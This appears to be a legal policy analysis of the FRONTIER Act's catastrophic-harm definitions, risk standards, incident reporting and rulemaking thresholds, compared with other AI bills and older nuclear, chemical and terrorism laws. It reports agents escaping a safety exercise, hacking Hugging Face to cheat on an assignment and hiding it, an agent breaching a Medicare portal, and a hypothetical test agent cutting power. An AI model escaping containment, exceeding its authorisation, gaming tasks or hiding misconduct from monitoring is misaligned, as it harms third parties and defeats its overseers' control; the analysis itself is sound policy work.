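The harm must also result from a model's help with a weapon, unsupervised conduct by a model that amounts to a cyberattack or serious crime, or a model's evasion of control. This requirement excludes accidents, even very large ones. Suppose a model recommends the same wrong drug dose to hundreds of hospitals, doctors follow the advice, and 200 patients die. The bill does not classify the risk of such an event as catastrophic. It would probably also exclude a pathogen that escapes from a vaccine laboratory, even if a model helped design it, because the researchers were not making a weapon.

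The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must materially contribute to the harm. Because the list includes storage, a developer that stores weights carelessly can contribute to an attack by whoever steals them. The model need not be the only cause, but its contribution would hardly be material if a terrorist cell used it only to translate hotel bookings.

The bill then excludes three things. The first is information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, which mainly protects military and intelligence uses but doesn't cover state police forces or allied armies. The third is harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This last exclusion is redundant because the main definition already requires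 a material contribution.

### How the other texts set the figures

The July bill copied most of this from California's SB 53. Counsel Stack, a legal research site, reproduces SB 53's definitions. The table compares the July bill and SB 53 with California's earlier SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act.

| Text | Scale of harm | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | "Mass casualties", which it did not define, or at least $500 million in damage | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon (mass casualties only); cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; a model acting with limited oversight in a way that would be a crime; other grave harms of comparable severity |
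| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Same as SB 53, but lost equity value does not count | Help that is not publicly available with any of those weapons or a cyber weapon; otherwise the same as SB 53 |
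| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Unintended conduct by the model; loss of control counts without any such harm |

The figures for the AI Kill Switch Act come from TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, the government could also act if it determined that a system was concealing its capabilities or evading shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill leaves the rules on which incidents count to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so the details could change.

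The FRONTIER Act is broader than SB 53 on hacking. The federal definition can apply when a criminal uses a frontier model to write destructive software and then launches the attack personally, because the model has helped with a cyber weapon. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only when the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight or has evaded control. However, the FRONTIER Act does not define "cyber weapon", and security researchers routinely write attack code to show that a flaw is real.

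The definition of harm in Anthropic's draft would limit the government's power much as the FRONTIER Act's would, because a court could block a model only if the model posed a catastrophic risk.

### Where the figures come from

The July bill gives no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion. New York's experience suggests that bargaining plays a large part in setting such thresholds. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 people, then agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul to lower it to 50, the number in California's law. Aligning the two states' laws makes compliance easier, but it is little evidence that 50 is the right number.

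The value of a statistical life offers one way to check the figures against each other. Federal agencies use it to weigh the costs of safety rules against the deaths they prevent, and they base it on what people will give up to reduce small risks. The Department of Transportation's value for 2024 is $13.7 million, which is the total that 100,000 people would pay to prevent one expected death if each would pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying.

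At this value, 50 deaths are equivalent to $685 million, and $1 billion to 73 deaths. The FRONTIER Act's two figures are therefore roughly consistent, with slightly more weight on lives. The extra weight is defensible because people tend to fear one disaster that kills 50 people more than they fear 50 separate fatal accidents, and because owners can insure property. The figures in Lieu's bill are closer still, at 10 deaths (equivalent to $137 million) and $100 million in property damage.

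The injury threshold matches the dollar threshold less closely. The department values avoiding a "serious" injury, the middle grade on its scale, at 10.5 percent of the value of a life, or about $1.4 million. Serious injuries to 51 people would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold at a value of about $73 million, while a $900 million theft would not. For consistency, a drafter could count several serious injuries as one death. But the simpler rule has some merit, because emergency responders can count casualties much faster than they can grade injuries.

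Inflation will also reduce the real value of the $1 billion property figure, while the 50-death figure stays the same. At 2.5 percent a year, $1 billion in 20 years will buy what $610 million buys now. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the coverage thresholds, partly on the basis of inflation, but not the harm figures. Adjusting the property figure automatically for inflation would keep it constant in real terms without giving the agency any discretion.

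### Two older triggers

Congress has tied legal consequences to the size of a disaster before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs liability and insurance for nuclear accidents. Under a rule added in 1966, if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies responsible lose certain defenses in court, such as the argument that a victim was partly at fault.

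The commission must find both a substantial release of radiation beyond the plant site and substantial damage there. Its regulations set numerical thresholds for both. A release is substantial if, for example, someone off the site could have received a whole-body dose of more than 20 rems. Damage is substantial if five people off the site die or are hospitalized within 30 days with radiation injuries, or if total off-site damage is likely to reach $5 million.

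The main test of the statutory definition came in March 1979, when a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and more than 100,000 people left the area. It was the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. More than a year later, in April 1980, the commission decided that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, because radiation doses off the site had been far below the commission's limits. Insurers still eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

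The negative answer did limited harm because compensation did not depend on it. Insurers opened an office nearby within days and began paying evacuees' living expenses. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order has no such fallback. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill makes the order the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

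The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 commits the federal government to share insurers' losses from acts of terrorism that the Treasury Secretary certifies. The Secretary cannot certify an act unless property and casualty insurance losses exceed $5 million. In April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called the attack an act of terror, but Treasury never certified it. The insured losses appear to have stayed below $5 million, partly because the count leaves out health and life insurance. At the Transportation Department's 2024 value of a statistical life, the three deaths alone would come to $41 million.

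This result is sensible for an insurance program, because insurers didn't need federal help to pay the claims. A safety law that counted only one kind of loss would make the same omission, with worse consequences. The terrorism program also shows how inflation erodes a fixed dollar threshold. Its $5 million minimum, set in 2002, would be about $9 million today. A bill to extend the program, which expires at the end of 2027, would raise the minimum to $10 million after 2028, according to the legislative site congress.wiki (2026). In *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, Hermann asks whether a backstop designed for physical attacks can work for catastrophic cyberterrorism.

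Both laws mostly count harm that has already happened. The FRONTIER Act applies its figures to a forecast, which is harder because there are no actual deaths or losses to count. The nuclear rules partly solve this problem by using radiation dose, which officials can measure before anyone falls ill. A comparable measure for AI might be the number of weapon-making steps that a group of novices can complete with a model's help.

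### Testing the wording on hard cases

**Mass fraud.** Suppose a frontier model commits 100,000 frauds of $15,000 each, for a total of $1.5 billion. Theft by false pretense is one of the listed crimes and money is property, so whether the definition applies depends mostly on what counts as a "single incident". The loss is well above the threshold if the whole campaign is one incident, but the largest loss is only $15,000 if each fraud is counted separately.

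A court could reasonably decide either way. After September 11, 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disputed whether the two plane strikes were one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars at stake. In 2004, one jury found that most of the insurers in its trial were bound by policy wording that made the attack a single occurrence, and another jury found two occurrences under other insurers' policies. A regulator could argue that one instruction to one model started all the frauds. The developer could answer that 100,000 conversations with different victims over several months do not count as a "single" event.

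Congress could require losses to be added together when they result from a related course of conduct within a year. The federal computer crime statute does something similar in government prosecutions, so an intruder's small losses on many computers can together meet its $5,000 threshold. This rule would combine the losses from a fraud campaign but not unrelated injuries involving a popular chatbot.

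The fraud case also exposes a weakness in the oversight condition. If the gang behind the campaign approves each victim and script, a defense lawyer could argue that the model acted under meaningful human oversight, even though the victims would lose the same amount. Limiting the condition to oversight intended to prevent the harm would remove this argument.

Suppose an AI agent used to test a utility's defenses goes beyond its instructions and cuts power to 10 million people for four days. That is arguably a cyberattack, which is one of the listed causes. Equipment damage and spoiled food come to $350 million, and businesses lose $6 billion in sales. Officials confirm 20 deaths.

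The $6 billion probably doesn't count. Courts usually distinguish damage to property from purely economic loss, such as the income a shop loses while it is closed. The government could argue that the bill's reference to "intangible property" includes lost business, but that argument would be weak for ordinary sales. It would have been easier to make under SB 1047, which referred to "damage" without limiting it to property.

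The death count is uncertain too. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that about 90 more people died in New York City during the August 2003 blackout than would normally be expected, far more than the number of deaths officials had attributed to the blackout at the time. A similar event would cross the threshold of 50 deaths if excess deaths count, but not if only confirmed deaths do. Congress could accept statistical estimates as evidence and include economic loss from the failure of critical infrastructure in the dollar figure.

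If an unsupervised trading agent hacked an exchange and caused a $2 trillion fall in share values, none of that loss would count under the July bill, because its definition of "property" excludes "the loss of value of equity". SB 53 has no such exclusion. The exclusion makes sense because share prices move for many reasons, and a law that counted these losses could treat a competitor's good product as evidence of catastrophic harm. Nvidia alone lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025, as investors reacted to DeepSeek's R1.

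The exclusion goes too far when an attack causes the fall in share value. It also produces odd distinctions, because the bill excludes losses in the value of shares but not bonds. A pension fund that lost $2 billion on each in the same attack could count only the loss on the bonds. If the agent stole shares, their owners would have lost property and the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. Congress could keep the exclusion for ordinary market reactions and remove it for losses from an attack on a market's systems.

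The bill's definition would not cover a seizure of political power that many people would consider worse than a $1 billion theft. Suppose officials use an obedient frontier model to watch their opponents, draft false legal pretexts and run ministries whose staff have refused to cooperate. They cancel an election without killing anyone, and no property is lost. People supervise the model throughout, and it never evades its user's control. The event therefore meets neither the definition's test for scale nor its test for cause.

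Other federal bills come closer to covering political harm. Hawley's 2025 evaluation bill lists serious erosions of civil liberties among its harms, according to Biometric Update, and the Sanders-Casar bill refers to the disempowerment of humanity. But adding political harm to the FRONTIER Act's definition would let the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss, decide which uses of AI threaten democracy and stop them by emergency order. An administration could use that power against its opponents. A broad definition is less dangerous in a bill like Hawley's, whose main purpose is to evaluate systems. Congress could require developers to test for hidden instructions that make a model serve a particular person or faction, without giving an official power over political uses in general.

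**A pathogen made with partly public information.** A model might help someone make a pathogen by taking facts from dozens of published papers, choosing among conflicting methods and working out why a particular experiment failed. Every fact could be public even if the finished guidance exists nowhere else. Although the developer would invoke the exclusion for public information, the better reading is that it does not apply, because scattered papers are not "substantially similar" in form to advice on one person's experiment, and diagnosing a failure is help that a library does not provide.

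The clause on weapons has a more serious flaw. It covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and unlike the exclusion, it doesn't disregard what other foundation models provide. If one company released an open model that gives dangerous help to anyone who asks, a second company could argue that such help is now publicly available, so its own model falls outside the clause. Even the first company could argue this about its own model after release. SB 53 avoids this problem because its test is whether the assistance is "expert-level". Congress could use the same test, or add the words "from a source other than a foundation model" to the clause.

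In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in property loss. Even a much larger breach might not reach the property figure, because copying a medical record leaves the original in place and a loss of privacy is hard to price.

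The July bill could still have required a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, with no minimum harm. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the breach would probably not have been reportable in California. But the FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace* says that any model that breaks out of its testing environment has evaded its developer's control. A developer could reply that an agent is not out of control if it oversteps while carrying out its assigned task and staff can still switch it off. If the incident did qualify, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary, but the bill would not have required it to tell Australia.

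### Whether the law would wait for mass death

The government would not have to wait for harm to reach the figure of 50 before acting, because the definition concerns a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Developers must plan for that risk before anyone is hurt, and the Secretary can act on one that is still "impending". The Medicare breach could even support an emergency order if investigators showed that the same agent was likely to enter hospital systems and disable life-support equipment.

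The complaint applies better to part of the AI Kill Switch Act. Its figures of 10 deaths and $100 million apply to conduct that has already caused harm, so the government could not act on that ground until the harm had occurred. But Lieu's bill also covers loss of control, which may come before any harm.

*Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the FRONTIER Act more narrowly, for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. That is right about emergency orders. If testers were certain that a model would help someone kill 40 people next week, and expected no more than 40 casualties, the Secretary could not suspend it under the bill, because the definition depends on the size of the worst event and not on how certain a smaller one is. Police could arrest the attacker, and a court might grant an injunction under other law, but neither is a reliable way to stop a model that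 many people can use.

Developers have good arguments for keeping the threshold high and numerical. Companies can plan for a threshold of 50 casualties more easily than for SB 1047's "other grave harms", which a future regulator could interpret broadly. A high threshold also keeps the agency focused on weapons and large attacks rather than every crime in which someone used a chatbot. Criminal law, product liability and consumer protection already cover many of the smaller harms.

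A fixed number provides less certainty than it seems to, because casualties are easy to count only after an event. Before one, a developer and the regulator may agree that a model could help with an attack but disagree about whether the attack would hurt 30 people or 300. The difference usually depends on the attacker's skill, the location and luck, which tests of the model do not measure. A threshold of 50 therefore works better as an indication of the scale of harm Congress has in mind than as a precise boundary.

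It would also help to set different thresholds for different orders. A full suspension that stops a company from selling a model for weeks can cost it billions of dollars, so a high threshold is reasonable. A narrower order, such as one that disables a single feature or blocks one group of users, costs much less. Lieu's 10 deaths or $100 million would be a reasonable threshold for that kind of order, applied to both expected harm and harm that has occurred.

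## How likely, how soon and how safe: the risk standards

A definition of catastrophic harm has no effect until the law also specifies how likely the harm must be, how soon it must be expected and how much a developer must do about it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives uses "foreseeable and material risk" for likelihood, "imminent catastrophic risk" for timing and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" for safeguards. It also lists the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report.

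### Foreseeable and material risk

The bill doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", so a court would look at what the words mean elsewhere in US law. In negligence cases, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that general kind of harm, whether or not they could have predicted the exact sequence of events. A developer that trains a model to break into networks should anticipate break-ins, even if it could not have guessed the target. "Foreseeable" excludes freak accidents but sets no minimum probability.

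"Material" is best known from securities law, where it determines what a company must tell investors. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether merger talks that might still fail are material depends on both the probability of the merger and its importance to the company. Under this test, a small chance of a very large event can be material.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million Americans. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, or about $1.4 billion at the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life, so the risk would probably be material under the *Basic* approach. But in a population of about 340 million, each person's chance of dying from such an attack that year is only 1 in 3.4 million. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, a 1980 case on benzene in workplaces,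 a plurality of the Supreme Court said a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor might well be. The model's risk falls between these examples, so the result depends on whether a court counts expected deaths or each person's chance of dying.

The bill also does not say over what period to measure the risk or whether to add up the risks from different models. If 20 models each carried this risk independently for ten years, the chance of at least one attack would be about 2 percent, yet each developer could still call its own yearly risk immaterial.

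Testing cannot establish the probability either. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, a developer would need about 30,000 realistic trials with no failures. Nobody can run a realistic trial of a mass-casualty attack, so any estimate of its probability will rest on judgment.

The bill's definition of acceptable mitigation refers to the "probability and magnitude" of catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not. Courts tend to presume that such differences are deliberate, so a developer could argue that "material" refers only to probability. Adding "probability and magnitude" to the harm clause would make clear that a remote chance of an enormous disaster counts.

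The bill also doesn't make clear whether it means the risk before or after a developer's safeguards. The test in the clause on safety frameworks is whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk", which suggests before. The test in the emergency-order section is whether the model's development or use "presents" an imminent risk, which suggests after. That combination is sensible, since a developer should plan for the failure of its safeguards, while the government has little reason to stop a model whose safeguards work. But both provisions use the same definition, and a developer could argue that its safeguards leave no material risk to plan for.

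### Is the harm near, or does the risk exist now?

In ordinary English, "imminent" means about to happen. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a risk could be "present" today even if the harm is years away. On that reading, "imminent" adds almost nothing, and the Secretary of Commerce could stop any model that poses a catastrophic risk.

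Other parts of the bill count against this reading. An IVO must refer a model to the Secretary if it falls short of acceptable mitigation "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". The word "imminent" would add little if every catastrophic risk were imminent. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court also relied on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a very broad statutory definition of the term.

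However, the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan suggests that the harm need not be hours away. It says that a developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order unless the imminence of the risk "forecloses them". The sponsors therefore expected some imminent risks to leave time for both.

Older statutes are clearer about what has to be near.

| Law | Test | What must be near |
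|---|---|---|
| Federal Mine Safety and Health Act | A condition could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before the operator can correct it | The harm, compared with the time a repair would take |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 7 | A chemical is likely to cause serious or widespread injury before an ordinary rule could prevent it | The harm, compared with the time rulemaking would take |
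| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act | Waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" | The threat, although the harm may come later |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | "Present or impending catastrophic risk" | Unclear |

The Supreme Court interpreted the waste law in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996). A restaurant company had cleaned up contaminated soil and then sued the land's former owners for the cost. The company lost because the waste was no longer dangerous when it sued. The Court agreed with a lower court that the threat must exist now, "although the impact of the threat may not be felt until later". The case is probably the best precedent for a broad reading of the FRONTIER Act, though the waste law's "may present" is looser than the bill's "presents".

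Whether the law requires the harm to be near, or only the risk to exist, matters most for open weights. Suppose testers find that a model would help a skilled group make a pathogen, and the developer plans to publish the weights tomorrow. An attack would take 18 months to prepare. If the harm must be near, the Secretary can't act until after thousands of people have copies. If the risk only has to exist, the Secretary can act today. But that standard would also let the Secretary stop a well-guarded research model that might become dangerous in ten years.

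The mining and chemicals laws suggest a middle course between these readings by comparing when the harm would arrive with how long it would take to prevent. The FRONTIER Act has no slower procedure for restricting a model, so it cannot copy the chemicals law's comparison with ordinary rulemaking. Congress could instead define a risk as imminent if waiting, say, 60 days would probably leave the government unable to prevent the harm. This definition would cover tomorrow's publication of the weights but not the research model.

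A statute could also omit probability and timing. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Officials can prove a capability more easily than a probability. But a test of capability alone would treat a system that could cause great harm but is very unlikely to do so the same as one that is about to cause it.

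### Weighing benefits against risk

The standard IVOs apply in their assessments requires a developer to reduce risk until a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh "its level of catastrophic risk". The sponsors kept this idea from their June discussion draft. A summary of that draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte lists acceptable mitigation among the defined terms.

A very large developer might claim that its new model has a 90 percent chance of adding $200 billion a year to the economy, for an expected benefit of $180 billion a year. Its assessor puts the chance that the model will enable an attack killing a million people at 1 percent a year. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year, or $137 billion at $13.7 million each. The expected benefit is larger, so the model passes, as it would at any risk below about 1.3 percent a year. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one such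 attack over ten years is nearly 10 percent.

Now suppose that a $1 billion security program would halve the risk. It would prevent $68.5 billion in expected losses, but the developer doesn't have to pay for it, because the model already passes. A court applying negligence law would instead ask whether the developer should have added the program. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals court reasoned that a barge owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The security program would easily meet that test.

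The bill's test can also reject the safer of two models. A less useful model from the same developer has benefits of $50 million a year and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing the same attack. Its expected loss is $137 million, so it fails, even though it is a thousand times less likely to cause the attack than the model that passes.

The bill does not specify whether to count a model's total benefits or only those beyond what existing models provide. If a rival's model already supplies most of the $200 billion and the new one adds $10 billion, counting only the added benefits lowers the highest risk that passes from 1.3 percent to about 0.07 percent. The bill also weighs all of a model's benefits against only its catastrophic risks, so frauds and injuries below the catastrophic threshold do not count against the model. Much of the benefit goes to the developer's customers and shareholders,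 while strangers bear much of the risk.

Defenders of the test can reply that no useful model has zero risk, and that a model that speeds up vaccine development might save more lives than it endangers. The bill does not require a dollar calculation, so an assessor could give extra weight to mass death or discount a developer's optimistic forecast. But another assessor could do the opposite and still comply. Subject to an exception, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO verified fall short of acceptable mitigation. The IVO could then contest the whole weighing of risks and benefits in court.

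### Chemicals and nuclear power

Congress used a similar balancing test in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". In practice, this meant weighing a chemical's dangers against its benefits and the cost of restricting it. The agency also had to choose the least burdensome restriction that was adequate. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most uses of asbestos.

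In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban, issued under section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act. The court found that the agency had not properly considered milder measures or justified the costs, and criticized its willingness to spend $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life. The EPA completed no other ban of an existing chemical under section 6 before Congress amended the law in 2016.

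Under the amendment, the EPA first decides whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". It considers costs and benefits only when choosing what to do about the risk. The amendment also removed the least-burdensome requirement. In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos, the only form still imported into the United States.

Nuclear regulation similarly separates the questions. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), an appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires. The commission may weigh costs when it requires protection beyond that level.

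The commission also adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. For a person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents, and a similar goal applies to cancer. A supporting goal is no more than one accident with serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If each of the roughly 95 US reactors only just met it, the country would have such an accident about once a century. The goals guide the commission's rules and do not bind plant owners directly, but they stay the same however valuable a plant's electricity is.

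The usual objection to fixed goals for AI is that nobody can calculate the probabilities. Nuclear engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but AI developers have no comparable data. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung accept much of this objection in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and rely mainly on the capability limits in day-to-day decisions. The objection is no reason to prefer the FRONTIER Act's test, however, because that test requires the same uncertain probability and also an uncertain forecast of benefits.

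The chemicals and nuclear laws support a two-part test. Congress could set a maximum level of risk that no economic benefit can justify, perhaps with an exception for models that would clearly save more lives than they endanger. Below that maximum, developers would have to adopt every safeguard whose benefit exceeds its cost. The first model above would then need the $1 billion program and might still fail, while the safer one might pass.

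### A duty of care

Senate negotiators were considering a broader approach in September. Their unpublished draft would require AI developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Stan. Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) wrote that the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats, and Sen. Amy Klobuchar (D-MN) wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

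A duty of care normally requires a person to act as a reasonable person would in the same circumstances. Courts usually apply it after something has gone wrong, by asking what precautions the defendant should have taken. Congress does not need to list those precautions, so what the duty requires can change as training and testing methods change.

The duty can also require more than an industry's normal practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lost cargo because their tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs carried them. This matters in AI because a handful of companies largely determine normal practice.

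A reasonableness standard leaves developers uncertain, because they learn for sure what was reasonable only when a court decides. California's legislature faced this problem with SB 1047 and replaced the bill's demand for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm with the more familiar "reasonable care". Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill.

The reported Senate wording refers to designing with a "goal," but a company could sincerely aim to prevent a catastrophe and still take inadequate precautions. The final text should require reasonable precautions and specify whether they must cover only risks the developer knows of or also those it should have discovered.

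The law should also specify whom the duty protects. A different federal proposal would make developers prevent and mitigate "foreseeable harm to users", according to the Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. That wording suits a chatbot that gives a user dangerous advice, but it would leave out most victims of an engineered pandemic, who would never have used the model, and a company hacked by someone else's AI agent.

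### Critical safety incidents

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Four kinds of events count as incidents, and only one requires actual harm. The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, is a good test of all four.

OpenAI's agents escaped a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Law360 calls the hack inadvertent and autonomous, meaning that OpenAI did not intend it and no person was directing the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in July 2026, and OpenAI published its own account five days later.

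| Event in the July bill | Requires harm? | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or copying of a frontier model's weights | No | No, if the agents took only answers |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | Yes | No, because nothing reported approaches the harm figures |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | No | Probably |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No, but it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

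This assumes that the agents ran on a model above the compute threshold, without which OpenAI would owe no report.

The deception category covers hiding misconduct from a developer's monitoring, which the agents seem to have attempted, but it excludes behavior in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". OpenAI could argue that a safety exercise is such an evaluation. The government could answer that an exercise designed to test how well agents complete an assignment is not designed to elicit deception, and that the exclusion should end once agents attack a real company. OpenAI could also deny that the cheating showed any increased risk of mass death.

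The case for reporting therefore depends mainly on the undefined term "loss of control". Even if OpenAI's staff could have switched the agents off at any time, a developer that doesn't know for nearly two weeks what its agents have done is not controlling them in any useful sense. A court would probably find that control was lost, but a company deciding whether to report could argue that it wasn't.

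The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns what happened, so OpenAI could have reported more than two weeks after the breach and still been on time. The victim may know before the developer does. The bill lets any member of the public submit a report, but the Under Secretary has to review only developers' reports and "may" review the rest. Requiring prompt review of reports from companies that an AI agent has attacked would help the government learn of such cases earlier.

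The same facts would not justify an emergency order without evidence that the agents were likely to cause harm on the statutory scale. This stricter standard is reasonable because a suspension burdens a developer far more than a report does. The breach should still affect how courts read "foreseeable", because no developer can now plausibly claim that an escape from a test environment could not be anticipated.

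### Containment and near misses

Under incident reporting, the government learns of an escape only after it happens, while containment rules are meant to prevent one. Subramanyam wanted such rules in the FRONTIER Act and, Kelley reported, was pushing for a committee markup in September. Biological laboratories offer a model because they match precautions to the organism, from ordinary benches for harmless bacteria to sealed suits for Ebola. A similar rule for AI could require stronger isolation and constant monitoring when developers test agents that are good at hacking.

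Another proposal would have moved incident reporting into its own bill. PYMNTS reported in June that the proposal's backer thought a separate bill might have a better chance of bipartisan support. A short bill would be easier to pass, but without the rest of the FRONTIER Act, the government might learn of a dangerous incident and have no new power to respond.

Neither kind of rule necessarily covers near misses. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and the last barrier stops it, nobody has lost control. The July bill then requires a report only if the agent also deceived its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk. Yet the attempt may reveal the same flaw as a successful escape.

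Aviation regulators collect this kind of evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration treats two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other as a near midair collision. NASA runs a confidential aviation reporting system, and pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty.

AI developers could object that their tests produce failed escapes all the time, sometimes on purpose, and that reporting each one separately would make the few that matter hard to find. The bill's exclusion for evaluations covers deception but not loss of control. If a developer built a fake exit inside a sealed environment to see whether a model would use it, and the model did, the developer might have to report it.

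The law could separate these cases by their effects, defining loss of control as when a model, without its developer's authorization, affects systems outside its test environment or keeps acting after an instruction to stop. That definition would cover the Hugging Face breach but not the fake exit. For near misses, developers could file a quarterly summary of the attempts that only the last safeguard stopped, which would show the government the pattern without a separate 72-hour report for each attempt.

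## How much Congress can leave to a regulator

Terms like "loss of control" and "imminent" would leave officials and courts to decide much of what the FRONTIER Act requires. Congress could decide more of it in advance by writing a more detailed statute. That would give companies clear notice of their duties, and courts would have little reason to reject a figure that Congress chose itself. But only Congress could then update the figure, and Congress is slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor as of September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

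A broad grant of authority stays workable longer, because an agency can change a rule without new legislation. But companies burdened by a new rule can challenge it in court, and the next administration can undo it. President Biden's 2023 reporting threshold, for example, lasted less than 15 months. Presidents have also had more control over the officials who write rules since June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials.

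### The power to raise the thresholds

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives takes a middle course. Congress would set the initial computing threshold and the revenue and spending amounts, which the Under Secretary could then "by regulation increase", but nothing in the bill lets the Under Secretary lower them. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds, decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase requires notice and comment, takes effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication, and does not cancel duties that arose earlier.

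When setting the thresholds, the Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, inflation and the effect on regulated companies. Inflation is a reason to raise a dollar threshold, while better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a computing threshold, because a dangerous model then takes fewer operations to train. The Under Secretary cannot lower the computing threshold, however, and can respond to better algorithms only by leaving it unchanged.

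Suppose that on the day the bill becomes law, it takes 10^26 operations to train a model that gives dangerous help with a pathogen. If the computing needed for that ability falls threefold a year, close to the halving every eight months that researchers have estimated, the requirement after two years is:

10^26 / 3^2 = 1.1 × 10^25 operations

At the chip prices used earlier, that is about $15 million of computing. The new model is as dangerous as the old one, but the act does not cover it. The first two-year review would be due at about this time. The Under Secretary could publish a finding that the law excludes the model but could not change the number to include it.

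Letting the agency lower the threshold would help, but the threshold would still lag behind technical progress. If writing the rule takes a year and companies then get 180 days' notice, the computing needed for a given ability falls about fivefold before the rule takes effect. The agency would have to choose a threshold suited to the date the rule takes effect, not the date it proposes the rule.

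### Should the power run both ways?

The sponsors wanted the agency to have "narrow" rulemaking authority (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance. A threshold that the agency can only raise serves both aims. A startup planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows, and can tell its investors, that the model will stay outside the act unless Congress changes the law. The restriction also stops the agency from widening its own jurisdiction, which regulators have some incentive to do.

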